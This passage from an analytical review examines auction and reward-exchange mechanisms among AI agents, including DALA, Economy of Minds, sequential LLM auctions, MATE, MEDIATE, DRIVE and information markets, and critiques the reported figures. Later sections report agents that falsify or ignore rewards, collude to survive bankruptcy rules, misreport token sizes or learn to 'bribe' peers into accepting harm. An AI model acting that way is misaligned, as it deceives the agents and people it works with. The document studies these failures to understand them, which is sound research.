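| SVAMP | 87.18 | 91.68 (AgentPrune-R) | 92.33 |
| AQuA | 70.34 | 78.60 (AgentPrune-R) | 80.92 |
| HumanEval | 71.68 | 90.30 (AgentPrune-R) | 91.21 |
| MATH-500 | 73.72 | 82.81 (AgentPrune-R) | 83.42 |

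DALA scored highest on every benchmark, but its lead was less than one percentage point on all of them except AQuA. On MATH-500, the lead is about three of the 500 problems. The results table does not show the spread across repeated runs. The text gives the lead over AgentPrune-R on GSM8K as 1.35 points, but the scores differ by only 0.35.

The savings in text are larger. These are the totals for two benchmarks, in millions of text tokens:

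| Method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| One model, plain prompting | 0.15 | 3.5 |
| DALA | 0.38 | 6.2 |
| AgentPrune-R | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| DyLAN | 1.2 | 14 |
| LLM-Debate | 1.5 | 22 |
| PHP | 2.6 | 26 |

DALA used about 60% less text than AgentPrune-R on MMLU and 17% less on GSM8K. The MMLU saving may be larger, because the paper's text gives a lower figure for DALA's use, 0.181 million, which fits the average reported in its ablation tests. Either way, DALA used far less text than the debate methods but more than a single model.

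Fan and colleagues also varied the budget for MMLU. With 1 million text tokens, agents sent full messages 31% to 49% of the time, depending on the subject, and were silent 3% to 6% of the time. With 100,000 tokens, they sent full messages 2% to 7% of the time and were silent 33% to 40% of the time. The researchers conclude that the agents have learned when to keep quiet. However, the program itself compresses messages and forces silence when the budget runs low, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the restraint was learned. The 3% figure for silence is also hard to reconcile with the bidding formula. At least one draft in each round must be no better than average, so 3% silence would require more than 30 agents, unless the program differs from the published formula.

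In ablation tests, the researchers removed one part of the system at a time.

| Version | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | Average text tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DALA | 84.32 | 96.18 | 3.22 |
| Simple rule in place of learned values | 75.77 | 86.35 | 4.13 |
| Bids not divided by length | 79.16 | 89.76 | 4.91 |
| Full message or silence only | 79.83 | 90.95 | 4.49 |
| Same budget in every round | 80.71 | 91.30 | 3.65 |
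| No charge for speaking (β = 0) | 77.48 | 88.27 | 6.23 |

Removing the charge nearly doubled the amount of text and lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, which is good evidence that letting agents speak without charge was harmful in this system. It isn't evidence for the VCG formula in particular, because none of these versions tried a simpler charge, such as a flat fee per text token. Dividing by length helped despite the selection problem, perhaps because it taught agents to write shorter messages. On MMLU, every reduced version did worse than a single model with plain prompting, so the parts seem to depend heavily on one another.

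### The Hayek machine and payment to the previous actor

In DALA, nobody receives the auction charge. In an older design, the winner pays the agent that acted just before it, so a reward at the end of a task can reach agents that helped at the beginning.

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) traces this design to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber later let agents set their own bids and required that payments neither create nor destroy credit. Eric Baum added strict property rights and called the result the Hayek machine, after the economist Friedrich Hayek.

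*Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* describes a later reimplementation in which the highest bidder buys "the world" from its previous owner and may act on it. The winner keeps any reward that arrives while it owns the world, then receives the next owner's payment. Agents with enough wealth can create children and give them some money in return for a share of their future profits. Earlier versions also charged a small tax and removed agents that ran out of money.

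In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, Baum (1999) tested the machine on Blocks World, a planning problem about rearranging stacks of blocks. In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2001) started from random computer code and obtained an economy that solved almost all random problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high. They report that competing methods solved problems with stacks of at most 8. The approach produced impressive results long before language models, although on narrow puzzles.

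### How Economy of Minds works

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with language-model agents. All agents use the same frozen model but differ in their prompts, bids and wealth. Each agent has one prompt for deciding when to act and another for deciding what to do.

At each step of a task, every agent reads the current state and decides from its prompt whether it is eligible. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins, with ties broken at random. It acts and pays its bid to the previous winner. The first winner pays "the house", meaning its payment leaves the economy. The last agent to act collects the reward for the result.

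Suppose three agents act in turn with bids of 2, 3 and 4, and the task then earns a reward of 10.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit | Profit if the task earns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 4 | 10 | 6 | −4 |

The payments between agents cancel, so the three profits add up to 8, the reward minus the 2 paid to the house. If the task fails, the third agent bears the whole loss, even if the first agent made the mistake. The first agent is affected only later. After enough failures, the third agent goes bankrupt, and the second may then find nobody willing to pay 4 for the state it produces. Once the second agent is gone too, the first loses its buyer.

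Agents pay rent from time to time, so one that never acts gradually loses its wealth. Between tasks, the program deletes bankrupt agents and adds new ones. It creates some by making small changes to the richest agent's prompt and others by rewriting the prompt of a bankrupt or poor agent to correct its failures. If an agent goes bankrupt during a task, the program removes it, restores the remaining agents' earlier wealth and runs the task again, up to a set number of attempts.

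Agents never revise their bids. When a newcomer first becomes eligible, the program sets its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, so the newcomer gets at least one chance to act. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the language model choose bids, giving every agent the same bid, and making bids proportional to wealth, but fixed bids worked best. They note Baum's finding that adjustable bids could cause speculative bubbles.

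Prices can still rise because new agents outbid the old ones. In the example, the third agent's profit of 6 makes it rich enough to be copied. A copy that bids 4.1 takes its place and pays the second agent a little more. Further copies can push the bid towards 10, which raises the second agent's income and makes its position worth copying too. The final reward thus gradually raises the price of earlier steps. An agent that bids more than its position is worth loses money and eventually disappears.

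Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid in a given situation settles close to the value of the best agent for it, within the small margin by which newcomers outbid their rivals. The proof assumes that payoffs stay statistically the same over time and that near-optimal newcomers keep appearing. In practice, an agent's payoff depends on who buys from it, and the buyers keep changing. Each agent also makes the same bid in every situation where it acts, so that bid can at best match its average value across them. The bankruptcy rule is effective against individual agents that overbid, but a colluding group can survive if it doesn't lose money as a whole.

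### Economy of Minds on five tasks

Qi and colleagues gave each agent only part of what a task required, such as a single tool, a single role or a very short output. They compared these groups with "complete" agents that could do everything themselves. These included ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and using tools, and GEA, in which complete agents also improve by sharing experience.

The main result is on MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers trained planners, executors and verifiers built on Llama 3.1 8B on 100 problems, starting with the easiest. Accuracy rose from 15.9% to 57.0%, above the 51.9% officially reported for the same model working alone. But the ablation results show that 57.0% was the best run. The mean was 43.9%, so training typically improved the group of handicapped agents greatly but left it 8 points below the single unrestricted agent. *Building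 an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026), an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, repeats the 57% without mentioning that it comes from the best run.

The table lists means and best runs separately where the paper gives both. Higher is better for the first three tasks, and lower is better for the last two.

| Task | Economy of Minds, mean | Economy of Minds, best | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
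| MATH (Llama 3.1 8B) | 43.9% | 57.0% | Complete agent 51.9% |
| Financial research | 52.5% | 65.0% | ReAct 45%, GEA 50%, debate among partial agents 50% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% | 20.0% | GEA 1.8% mean, 5.0% best |
| Accelerator design (energy × delay) | 39.3, averaged over 24 designs | – | ReAct 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Cloud data transfer (cost) | 673 | 657 | OpenEvolve 930, best of repeated attempts 999 |

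With Gemma 2 9B in place of Llama, the reported MATH score rose from 4.2% to 45.1%, against 44.3% for the complete agent.

The financial and scientific tests each had only 20 questions, so one question is worth 5 percentage points. The paper's main comparison uses a financial research score of 60%, two questions more than GEA or debate. The best scientific score, 20%, means 4 correct answers, compared with 1 for GEA's best. Among the scientific agents, descendants of a single executor accounted for nine of the eleven successful training episodes. The executor's prompt grew from four general instructions to eight specific checks, such as comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns and substituting the result back into the original equations.

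In accelerator design, agents search for efficient ways to run a neural network's calculations on a chip. The economy achieved half the average energy-delay product of DOSA, an optimisation method that doesn't use a language model. However, one complete agent came within 10% of the economy's result, so most of the gain came from using a language model rather than from the economy.

The cloud task asks agents to improve a program that moves data between regions as cheaply as possible. Qi and colleagues report a cost of 673, which they describe as the average of three attempts in one place and as the best result in another. OpenEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the better versions, did clearly worse whether 673 is the average or the best. It ran for 300 iterations against 30 episodes of the economy, but one episode can involve several agents and many steps, so an iteration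 and an episode don't represent equal effort. According to John, the team still plans to compare groups with single models on equal computing budgets.

The ablations for financial research give some idea of which parts of the economy matter:

| Version | Mean (%) | Best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5 | 65.0 |
| No auction | 48.0 | 58.5 |
| No copying of rich agents | 33.5 | 60.0 |
| No rewriting of failed agents | 26.0 | 40.0 |

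Removing the auction lowered scores by an average of 4.5 points, slightly less than one test question is worth. Removing either of the two ways of creating new agents lowered them by 19 points or more. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from rewriting prompts in response to success and failure, and the auction's contribution is small enough to be uncertain. On MATH, multiplying the rent by 10, cutting rewards to a fifth or quadrupling them lowered the mean by 2 to 5 points. Training on the hardest problems first reduced the final score from about 57% to 47%.

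Qi and colleagues also tested whether an agent with every tool would take over the financial economy. Its descendants multiplied briefly, then fell back to a single agent, while some families of specialists grew to between 5 and 8 members. The generalist's prompt accumulated broad instructions, whereas the specialists' prompts became more precise.

### Auctions between agents that seek a profit

If agents bid the full value of acting, their profits fall towards zero. That is harmless when one operator runs every agent, but a firm that pays for its own agent's computing would have no reason to take part. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues studied markets in which agents adjust their bids to make a profit in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026). They point out that the agents in Economy of Minds don't, because the program fixes their bids.

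Their market keeps the same chain of payments. An agent buys the current state of a task, works on it and sells the new state to the next agent. Its profit is the sale price minus the purchase price and the cost of running its language model. The agent that finishes the task collects the final reward.

A theoretical result from 2020 showed that a second-price version of this market can reach the best possible overall policy if every agent has an exact clone. The clone makes the two highest bids equal, so the buyer pays the full value. But the buyer then makes no profit, and no owner would want to clone its own agent. Gemp and colleagues therefore asked what happens when competitors are similar but not identical.

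They compared three auction rules. The table shows the payments when the two highest bids are 8 and 6, and what happens when the only interested buyer values the state at 8.

| Rule | Buyer pays | Seller receives | Platform adds | With only one buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 6 | 8 | 2 | Buyer pays 0 and the platform pays the seller 8 |
| Credit-conserving second-price | 6 | 6 | 0 | Seller receives 0 |
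| First-price | 8 | 8 | 0 | Buyer learns to bid almost 0, and the seller receives almost 0 |

The researchers tested these rules in a simulated translation market. The agents passed a text from one language to another, and a completed task earned $1. Translating from French to English through Spanish cost $0.02, compared with $0.50 for the direct route. With one agent for each pair of languages, the agent that translated from Spanish to English had no competitor and could buy Spanish texts for almost nothing. The agent supplying them could not cover its costs and went bankrupt. Its exit left other sellers with fewer buyers, and the failures spread back through the chain of sellers until the market collapsed. The ordinary second-price auction avoided this only through large subsidies, including $0.88 for a single sale.

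Adding competitors with slightly different costs solved the problem without subsidies. The market worked under some bidding methods with two agents for each language pair, and under all of them with four. Gemp and colleagues then used first-price auctions for their other experiments.

### How the agents learn what to bid

In a first-price auction, an agent profits only if it wins with a bid below what the state is worth to it. Suppose an agent expects to sell its work for 9 and spend 1 on computing, so the state is worth 8 to it. If it bids three quarters of that, it pays 6 when it wins and makes a profit of 2. Bidding a lower fraction would bring a larger profit per win but fewer wins.

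Each agent has a small network that estimates the value of a state and chooses this fraction. The language models themselves don't change. Gemp and colleagues compared four ways of learning the fraction:

- Mirror descent lowers it after a win and raises it after a loss. The steps are larger when the agent is less certain of the state's value.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the lowest fraction that would win and bids a random draw from it. Even when the distribution is centred on the right answer, the agent bids too little about half the time.
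- The Bayes-optimal method uses the same distribution but picks the fraction with the highest expected profit. It can get stuck, because losing with a low bid only confirms what it expected and teaches it little about how much more it needed to bid.
- PPO adjusts the fraction according to whether a profit was above or below the recent average. When competition increases, even successful bids bring less profit than before, so PPO wrongly learns to bid lower.

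Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal method failed in the translation market with two competitors, where losing a few auctions to the wrong agent could break the chain. PPO and mirror descent succeeded there, but PPO did much worse in two larger tests.

One of these was the News Market, built from 1,000 fictional controversies so that models could not answer from memory. Four kinds of publisher held separate sets of documents. Two agents competed to search each set, and a sales agent assembled the final answer. The other was HotpotQA, where each answer depends on two of ten paragraphs. Ten agents saw one paragraph each, and three others competed to answer. Both markets used a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Costs are in US cents per task.

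| Method | News Market success | Cost | HotpotQA success | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small-model ReAct agent | 48.4% | 0.035 | 84.8% | 0.042 |
| One Gemini 3.1 Pro ReAct agent | 78.8% | 1.060 | 91.2% | 1.677 |
| Market with PPO | 40.0% | 0.053 | 58.0% | 0.292 |
| Market with mirror descent | 73.4% | 0.102 | 85.0% | 0.344 |

In the News Market, mirror descent raised the small model's performance most of the way to the larger model's at about a tenth of the cost. On HotpotQA, the market was no more accurate than one small-model agent and cost eight times as much, although its agents were handicapped by seeing only one paragraph each.

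These costs include an assessor, a language model that scores from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be at the current step. The bidding networks use these scores. Without the assessor, the cost per task falls to 0.054 cents in the News Market and 0.019 cents in HotpotQA. Gemp and colleagues exclude the assessor when they report an 87-fold saving over the larger model in HotpotQA. With the assessor included, the saving is about fivefold.

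The assessor also makes the market less decentralised than it appears. In the News Market, its instructions are to score the sales agent at 0 or 1 until the necessary facts are available, and to favour the publishers that hold the missing facts. A central prompt therefore sets much of the order in which the agents should act. The bidding still has to turn the scores into prices, and PPO's failure with the same assessor shows that this step matters.

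The researchers compared the market with a router on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The router, a central controller that decides what to do next, was a prompted language model that read each solution and a reviewer's comments and chose whether to refine the solution or stop. In the market, three generators competed to write a solution, three verifiers to check it and three refiners to improve it. A submitter could end the process by outbidding the verifiers or refiners. All agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash, and their bidding networks learned with PPO.

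| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.17% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.54% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.80% | 2 |
| Prompted router | 72.59% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.83% | 0.28 |

The auction's lead of 2.2 points over the router was statistically significant, but the auction had learned when refinement was worthwhile from training problems, while the router relied on a fixed prompt. A router trained on the same problems and given the assessor's scores would be a fairer comparison, and might close the gap. Counting only refinements also leaves out the computation used by the assessor.

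All the agents in these experiments considered only the profit from their next sale. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

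## What do learning agents do when they can send each other rewards?

In DALA, an agent's payment lowers the reward it trains on, and no other agent receives the amount deducted. In peer incentivisation, one agent sends a number to another, and the recipient adds it to its own reward and learns from the sum. If a delivery robot gives way at a junction and a second robot sends it a reward of 1, training makes the first robot more likely to give way again. The number is called a token in these systems, but "reward token" is more accurate because no agent holds or spends it.

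Researchers mostly test the idea in social dilemmas, which are games where each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone would be better off if all cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma used in most of these studies, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3.

### One exchange under MATE

Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe a protocol called MATE, short for Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange. It runs after every step of the game:

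1. Request. Each agent checks whether the step went at least as well as it expected. If so, it sends a reward token of a fixed size x to every neighbour, meaning every agent it can communicate with.
2. Response. Each recipient adds x to its own reward from the game and repeats the check. It replies with +x if the check passes and −x if it fails.
3. Learning. Each agent trains on its game reward, plus the largest request it received, plus the smallest response it received.

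The check is whether

r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0

where r is the reward being checked, γ is the discount factor, and V is the agent's own estimate of the rewards still to come. Using the smallest response means that a single dissatisfied neighbour counts, however many others are content.

If agents A and B have been choosing at random in the prisoner's dilemma with x = 1, each expects an average reward of −1.5 per step. When their prospects look the same before and after the step, the check reduces to whether the reward is at least −1.5.

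| Actions | Game rewards (A / B) | Exchange | Rewards used for training (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 / −1 | Both send 1, and both reply +1 | 1 / 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0 / −3 | A sends 1. That lifts B only to −2, so B replies −1 | −1 / −2 |
| Both defect | −2 / −2 | None | −2 / −2 |

In the original game, A gains by defecting whatever B does. After the exchange, A does better by cooperating if B cooperates (a payoff of 1 rather than −1) and equally well either way if B defects. A reward token of 1 is just large enough to remove A's incentive to defect.

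The check compares a result with the agent's expectations rather than detecting cooperation itself. Those expectations change during training and come to include earlier reward tokens, so the table describes an early stage of learning and may not hold later.

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with several other methods, running each 20 times. In naive learning, agents train on their game rewards alone. In LIO, each agent trains a second network to decide what rewards to give the others. In gifting, agents can send a reward as an extra action. MATE and LIO were among the best methods in the prisoner's dilemma, while gifting and naive learning ended in mutual defection.

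In the coin game, an agent gains 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. MATE achieved the highest joint reward with both two and four agents. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, so greedy picking destroys the supply. With six agents, MATE did about as well as naive learning. With twelve, it did best, and its harvest held steady while those of LIO, gifting and naive learning eventually declined.

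These results depend on the check taking future rewards into account. A simpler version, which compares each reward with the average so far, led to mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and had the lowest joint reward of any learning method in the larger Harvest game.

### How MEDIATE sets the size of the reward

Phan and colleagues normally set the token size, x, to 1. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2025) tried eleven sizes from 0 to 8 in the coin game. A size of 1 worked well with two, four and six agents, although 1.5 was better in larger groups. It failed when the researchers divided all the game's rewards by ten. Agents also cooperated less when their tokens differed in size, even if each size worked well when all agents used it.

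MEDIATE therefore adjusts the size automatically and makes the agents agree on it. Each agent i starts with xᵢ = 0.1 and updates it after every epoch, a batch of ten episodes:

change in xᵢ = α × [(V_new − V_old) / V_old] × |r_min|

V_old and V_new are the agent's summary value estimates for the previous and current epochs. To compute each one, the agent averages its estimates over all steps in each episode, then takes the median across episodes. The term r_min is the lowest game reward the agent has ever received, and α is 0.1. If V rises from 10 to 12 and r_min is −2, the change is 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 0.04, so the size goes from 0.10 to 0.14. The program sets any negative result to 0.

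Altmann and colleagues found that the reward sizes xᵢ settled within about 1,000 epochs and took this as a sign that the mechanism works as intended. But the formula stops changing xᵢ as soon as the value estimates stop changing. It doesn't measure how large a reward must be to change another agent's behaviour, so xᵢ can settle at the wrong size.

The agents then agree on the average of their sizes through additive secret sharing, in which each agent splits its number into random parts that add up to it. Here is an example with three agents:

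| Agent and its own size | Part for A | Part for B | Part for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.6 | 2.1 | −4.0 | 2.5 |
| B: 0.9 | −1.0 | 3.2 | −1.3 |
| C: 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Total received | 1.8 | −0.5 | 1.7 |

Each agent keeps one part and sends the rest to the other agents. It then adds up the parts it holds and announces only the total. The three totals sum to 3.0, so everyone can work out the average of 1.0 without seeing anyone else's number. In Harvest, where agents can reach only those nearby, they forward the totals over several steps.

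With only two agents, this hides nothing, because each can double the average and subtract its own size to get the other's. The average also relies on agents reporting their sizes honestly. In a group of three, an agent that overstates its size by 3 raises everyone's size by 1.

### MEDIATE's results

MEDIATE has two versions. Both use the agreed size in the exchange, but MEDIATE-I then updates the agent's own previous size, while MEDIATE-S updates the agreed one. As an ablation, Altmann and colleagues tested AutoMATE, which adjusts the sizes without any agreement. The table shows the final averages over eight runs. The coin columns give the share of collected coins that matched the collector's colour, and the Harvest column gives the joint reward of six agents.

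| Method | Coin game, 2 agents, rewards divided by 10 | Coin game, 6 agents | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEDIATE-S | 0.93 | 0.50 | 1212 |
| MEDIATE-I | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1232 |
| AutoMATE | 0.86 | 0.18 | 1204 |
| MATE (size 1) | 0.69 | 0.39 | 1177 |
| LIO | 0.69 | 0.17 | 1192 |
| Gifting with a budget | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1232 |
| Zero-sum gifting | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1230 |
| Naive learning | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1220 |

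An agent that ignored colour would score 0.50 with two agents and about 0.17 with six, so naive learning was no better than chance. With the smaller rewards, most of the improvement over MATE came from adjusting the size. With six agents, agreement mattered more, and AutoMATE did much worse than a shared, fixed size of 1. MEDIATE-S's lead over MATE with six agents is uncertain because its reported score is 0.50 ± 0.16.

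In Harvest, MEDIATE-I finished 1% above naive learning, which is within the reported spread, and MEDIATE-S finished slightly below naive learning. These scores don't support Altmann and colleagues' description of MEDIATE as superior in all three games.

### When the game's rewards change

The failure of a fixed size follows from a simple condition, which Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, derive for any prisoner's dilemma. Write R for the reward from mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. MATE changes R to R + 2x, T to T − x and S to S + x, and leaves P alone. Cooperation is then the best reply to a cooperator if R + 2x ≥ T − x, and to a defector if S + x ≥ P. Together these give

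x ≥ max{P − S, (T − R)/3}

For the game above, the minimum is max{1, 1/3} = 1. If every reward grew tenfold, it would be 10.

DRIVE is an alternative in which the size of the incentive isn't fixed. An agent whose step went at least as well as expected sends its actual reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reward it was sent, and both agents adjust their rewards by this difference. Suppose A defects and earns 0 against B, whose average is −3. B replies with −3, so A trains on −3 and B on 0. This swaps their rewards and leaves A with no reason to defect.

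The researchers tested DRIVE in four games whose rewards grew, shrank, jumped or oscillated during training. DRIVE maintained its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE with x = 1 deteriorated in every case but one and sometimes did worse than naive learning. When the rewards didn't change, the two methods performed about equally well. The comparison didn't include MEDIATE, so it doesn't show whether adjusting the token size automatically would have coped with the changing rewards. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) describes another variant that adapts the token size and also makes agents penalise themselves for inequality. This variant reportedly outperformed MATE in a four-agent test.

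### Agents built on quantum circuits

In *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026) applied these protocols to agents that use a quantum circuit instead of a neural network. They simulated the circuits on ordinary computers and ran each method 15 times in three two-player games.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the MEDIATE variants settled on token sizes near 0.7. Their agents both cooperated in 73% to 83% of steps, compared with over 87% for MATE agents. Adjusting the token size automatically therefore brought no benefit where a size of 1 already worked. MATE and MEDIATE also did well in the other two games, Stag Hunt and Chicken.

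Agents that could exchange two-bit messages with no rewards attached mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma but had some success in Stag Hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. Messages alone seem to help only when the agents' interests already partly coincide, though this is based on one small experiment. The quantum circuits did badly in Harvest, often worse than random play, but that test compared circuit designs, so it is weak evidence about the protocols.

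### Why these tokens are not money

Agents lose nothing by sending reward tokens under MATE, because the formula for their training reward doesn't include the tokens they send and they have no balance to run down. The recipient can't save a token or pass it on. It counts only the largest request it receives, so ten neighbours sending 1 each have the same effect as one neighbour sending 1.

In the worked example, when A defects, A loses 1 and B gains 1. A loses the 1 because B rejected its request, not because A transferred it to B. If B had accepted, both would have gained. When both cooperate, the exchange adds 4 to their combined training reward, which a transfer between them could not do.

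Other forms of peer incentivisation do impose a cost or a limit:

| Method | What sending costs the sender |
|---|---|
| MATE and MEDIATE | Nothing |
| DRIVE | Nothing for sending, but the reply can lower its training reward |
| LIO | A penalty in training the network that chooses rewards |
| Gifting with a budget | Part of a limited allowance |
| Zero-sum gifting | The full amount, deducted from its own reward |

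Only zero-sum gifting resembles an ordinary payment, and the agents in Kölle and colleagues' experiments soon stopped using it. This is unsurprising, because the sender gives up reward immediately, while any benefit depends on the recipient later changing its behaviour, which it hasn't agreed to do. In Economy of Minds, by contrast, an agent gets the right to act as soon as it pays.

The size of a MATE or MEDIATE reward token is a training setting, not a market price, because no agent has to give up anything to send one. The experiments show that these tokens can help agents learn to cooperate but provide no evidence about what an agent would pay for a message.

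### Agents that ignore or falsify rewards

Reward tokens can't be exchanged for anything, so a firm that cares only about deliveries has a reason to leave them out of its robot's training. Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, tested the effect of ignoring rewards in simulated robots that used LIO. One robot ignored the rewards it received but kept rewarding the others, and it consistently earned more from the game than they did.

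In an escape-room task, the group learned faster when one robot ignored incentives. Some robots had to take a small penalty for pulling a lever so that the others could leave and collect a large reward. Groups of two found the best solution after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, and groups of four after 10,500 instead of 14,000, probably because the selfish robot's refusal to pull the lever settled early on who had to do it. Nikkhoo and colleagues don't claim the same benefit in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best joint result requires everyone to cooperate.

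Falsified rewards were more damaging. When one robot sent the others a large reward whatever they did, the other robots could no longer tell good actions from bad, and their success rate fell sharply. These rewards stopped agents from learning, whereas the false messages in the 2020 experiments misled them about their surroundings. Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest having agents explore partly independently of the protocol, or giving a central unit control over the exchange.

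MATE's rules keep the training reward between r − x and r + 2x, so an agent that follows them can't be swamped by one enormous reward. However, Phan and colleagues warn that if x is too large, an agent may learn to "bribe" the others into accepting harm, a problem related to collusion. They also tested groups in which one agent skipped requests, ignored responses or left the protocol. Cooperation fell in the four-agent coin game but stayed above naive learning, and it didn't fall in the twelve-agent Harvest game. They didn't test false responses. Because each agent counts only the worst response it receives, one dishonest neighbour could penalise it every time it sends a request.

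Altmann, Phan and colleagues acknowledge that DRIVE is also vulnerable to false responses. They argue that withholding requests brings no stable advantage, but their own analysis of the two-player game gives reason to doubt this. An agent that sends no requests keeps its full reward of T when it alone defects, and it loses nothing when both agents cooperate, because the exchange then changes neither reward. They leave safeguards, such as random audits, to future work.

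## How can an agent buy information it has not seen?

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described a paradox in the trade of information. A buyer has to see information to know what it is worth, but has no reason to pay after seeing it. The buyer could calculate an average value in advance if it knew what the information covered and how reliable the seller was, but it may know neither when the seller is unfamiliar.

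The seller could insist on payment before showing anything, but Schlegel and Sun (2025) explain in *Conditional Recall* that good sellers then leave the market. Suppose sellers offer three kinds of report in equal numbers, and buyers can't tell them apart.

| Report | Worth to the buyer | Cost of gathering it |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 10 | 7 |
| Fair | 6 | 5 |
| Poor | 2 | 1 |

An average report is worth 6 tokens, so buyers pay at most 6. That doesn't cover the cost of a good report, so the sellers of good reports stop gathering them. The remaining reports are worth 4 tokens on average, which doesn't cover the cost of a fair report, so the sellers of fair reports stop too. Only poor reports are left. Every report was worth more than it cost, and selling one of each would have produced a gain of 5 tokens, but the market now produces a gain of 1.

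*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) mentions two older remedies. A seller can release information in pieces and collect a payment for each, or it can commit to selling the information to the buyer's competitors if the buyer uses it without paying. Both were designed for people, who can't forget what they have read.

### A market whose buyers forget what they reject

Reading a passage doesn't change a language model's weights. The passage exists only in the text that a program supplies with each request, and the program can delete it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market called the Information Bazaar on this idea. It works as follows:

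1. Request. The buyer's agent posts a question and the most it may spend.
2. Offers. The sellers' agents search their documents and reply with a limited number of passages. Each offer contains the full passage, its price and a relevance score.
3. Inspection. Ranking programs pick out the three most relevant passages, and a language model reads them alongside the question and the prices.
4. Purchase or erasure. The model buys the passages it wants, and the program deletes the others from its memory.
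5. Follow-up. The agent can ask further questions prompted by what it has bought. It then writes an answer using only purchased passages.

The sellers offered passages from 725 research papers on language models. Llama 2 70B wrote questions that particular passages could answer, and the researchers kept the best 110. A formula based on the first author's citations set the prices, so sellers couldn't adjust them to demand.

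Rahaman and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B as buyers. When offered two rewordings of the same passage at the same price, GPT-4 and Llama 2 consistently avoided buying both. GPT-3.5 did so only when its prompt told it to stage a debate between a character who wanted the best information and another who objected to overspending. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 made more errors when one version cost more than the other. The order of the offers also affected the models' choices. Among three passages, GPT-3.5 was biased against the first, Llama 2 preferred the last to the middle one, and GPT-4 was slightly biased against the last. All three models are now several generations old, and newer ones may not make the same mistakes.

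To see how price affected demand, the researchers varied the price of the passage known to answer the question from 0 to 80 tokens, while two alternatives stayed at 10. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the alternatives as the price rose. Llama 2 was less likely to buy the passage when it was very cheap than at a moderate price, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of low quality.

The researchers also compared buyers that could read the passages with buyers that saw only the paper and section titles. Buyers that could read the passages bought only the right one more often, by 18% for Llama 2, 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5. The exact size of these effects is unclear because the reported changes for the four possible outcomes don't add up to zero, as changes in percentage points should.

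In tests of the whole market, the buyers used Llama 2, and GPT-4 judged pairs of answers. Answers improved as the budget rose from 10 to 200 tokens, with an average passage costing about 10. For the same spending, buyers that could inspect passages gave better answers, especially at higher spending. Without inspection, answers stopped improving at about 50 tokens. In a check of 50 judgements, GPT-4 agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

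These results support letting the buyer read before it pays, at least when sellers are honest. The passages came from existing research papers, so no seller had written one to persuade the model reading it.

### Making the erasure credible

In the simulation, the researchers' own program deleted the rejected information. In a real market, the seller would have to trust whoever runs the buyer's agent to delete it. Schlegel and Sun suggest using a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps its data hidden even from the computer's operator. It can also produce an attestation, a signed proof of which program it is running. Before sending any information, the seller can use this proof to check that the program will delete whatever the buyer rejects. However, researchers have extracted secrets from such hardware by measuring side effects such as the timing of memory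 access.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose that the buyer's and seller's agents negotiate inside this hardware. If they agree, the system releases the information and the payment together. If they don't, it deletes everything. To guard against breaches, the parties can split the secret between several hardware providers so that at least k of them would have to collude to read it. If each provider's breach has a probability p of being noticed, and each colluder loses C when that happens, the arrangement can protect information worth up to

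k × C × [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

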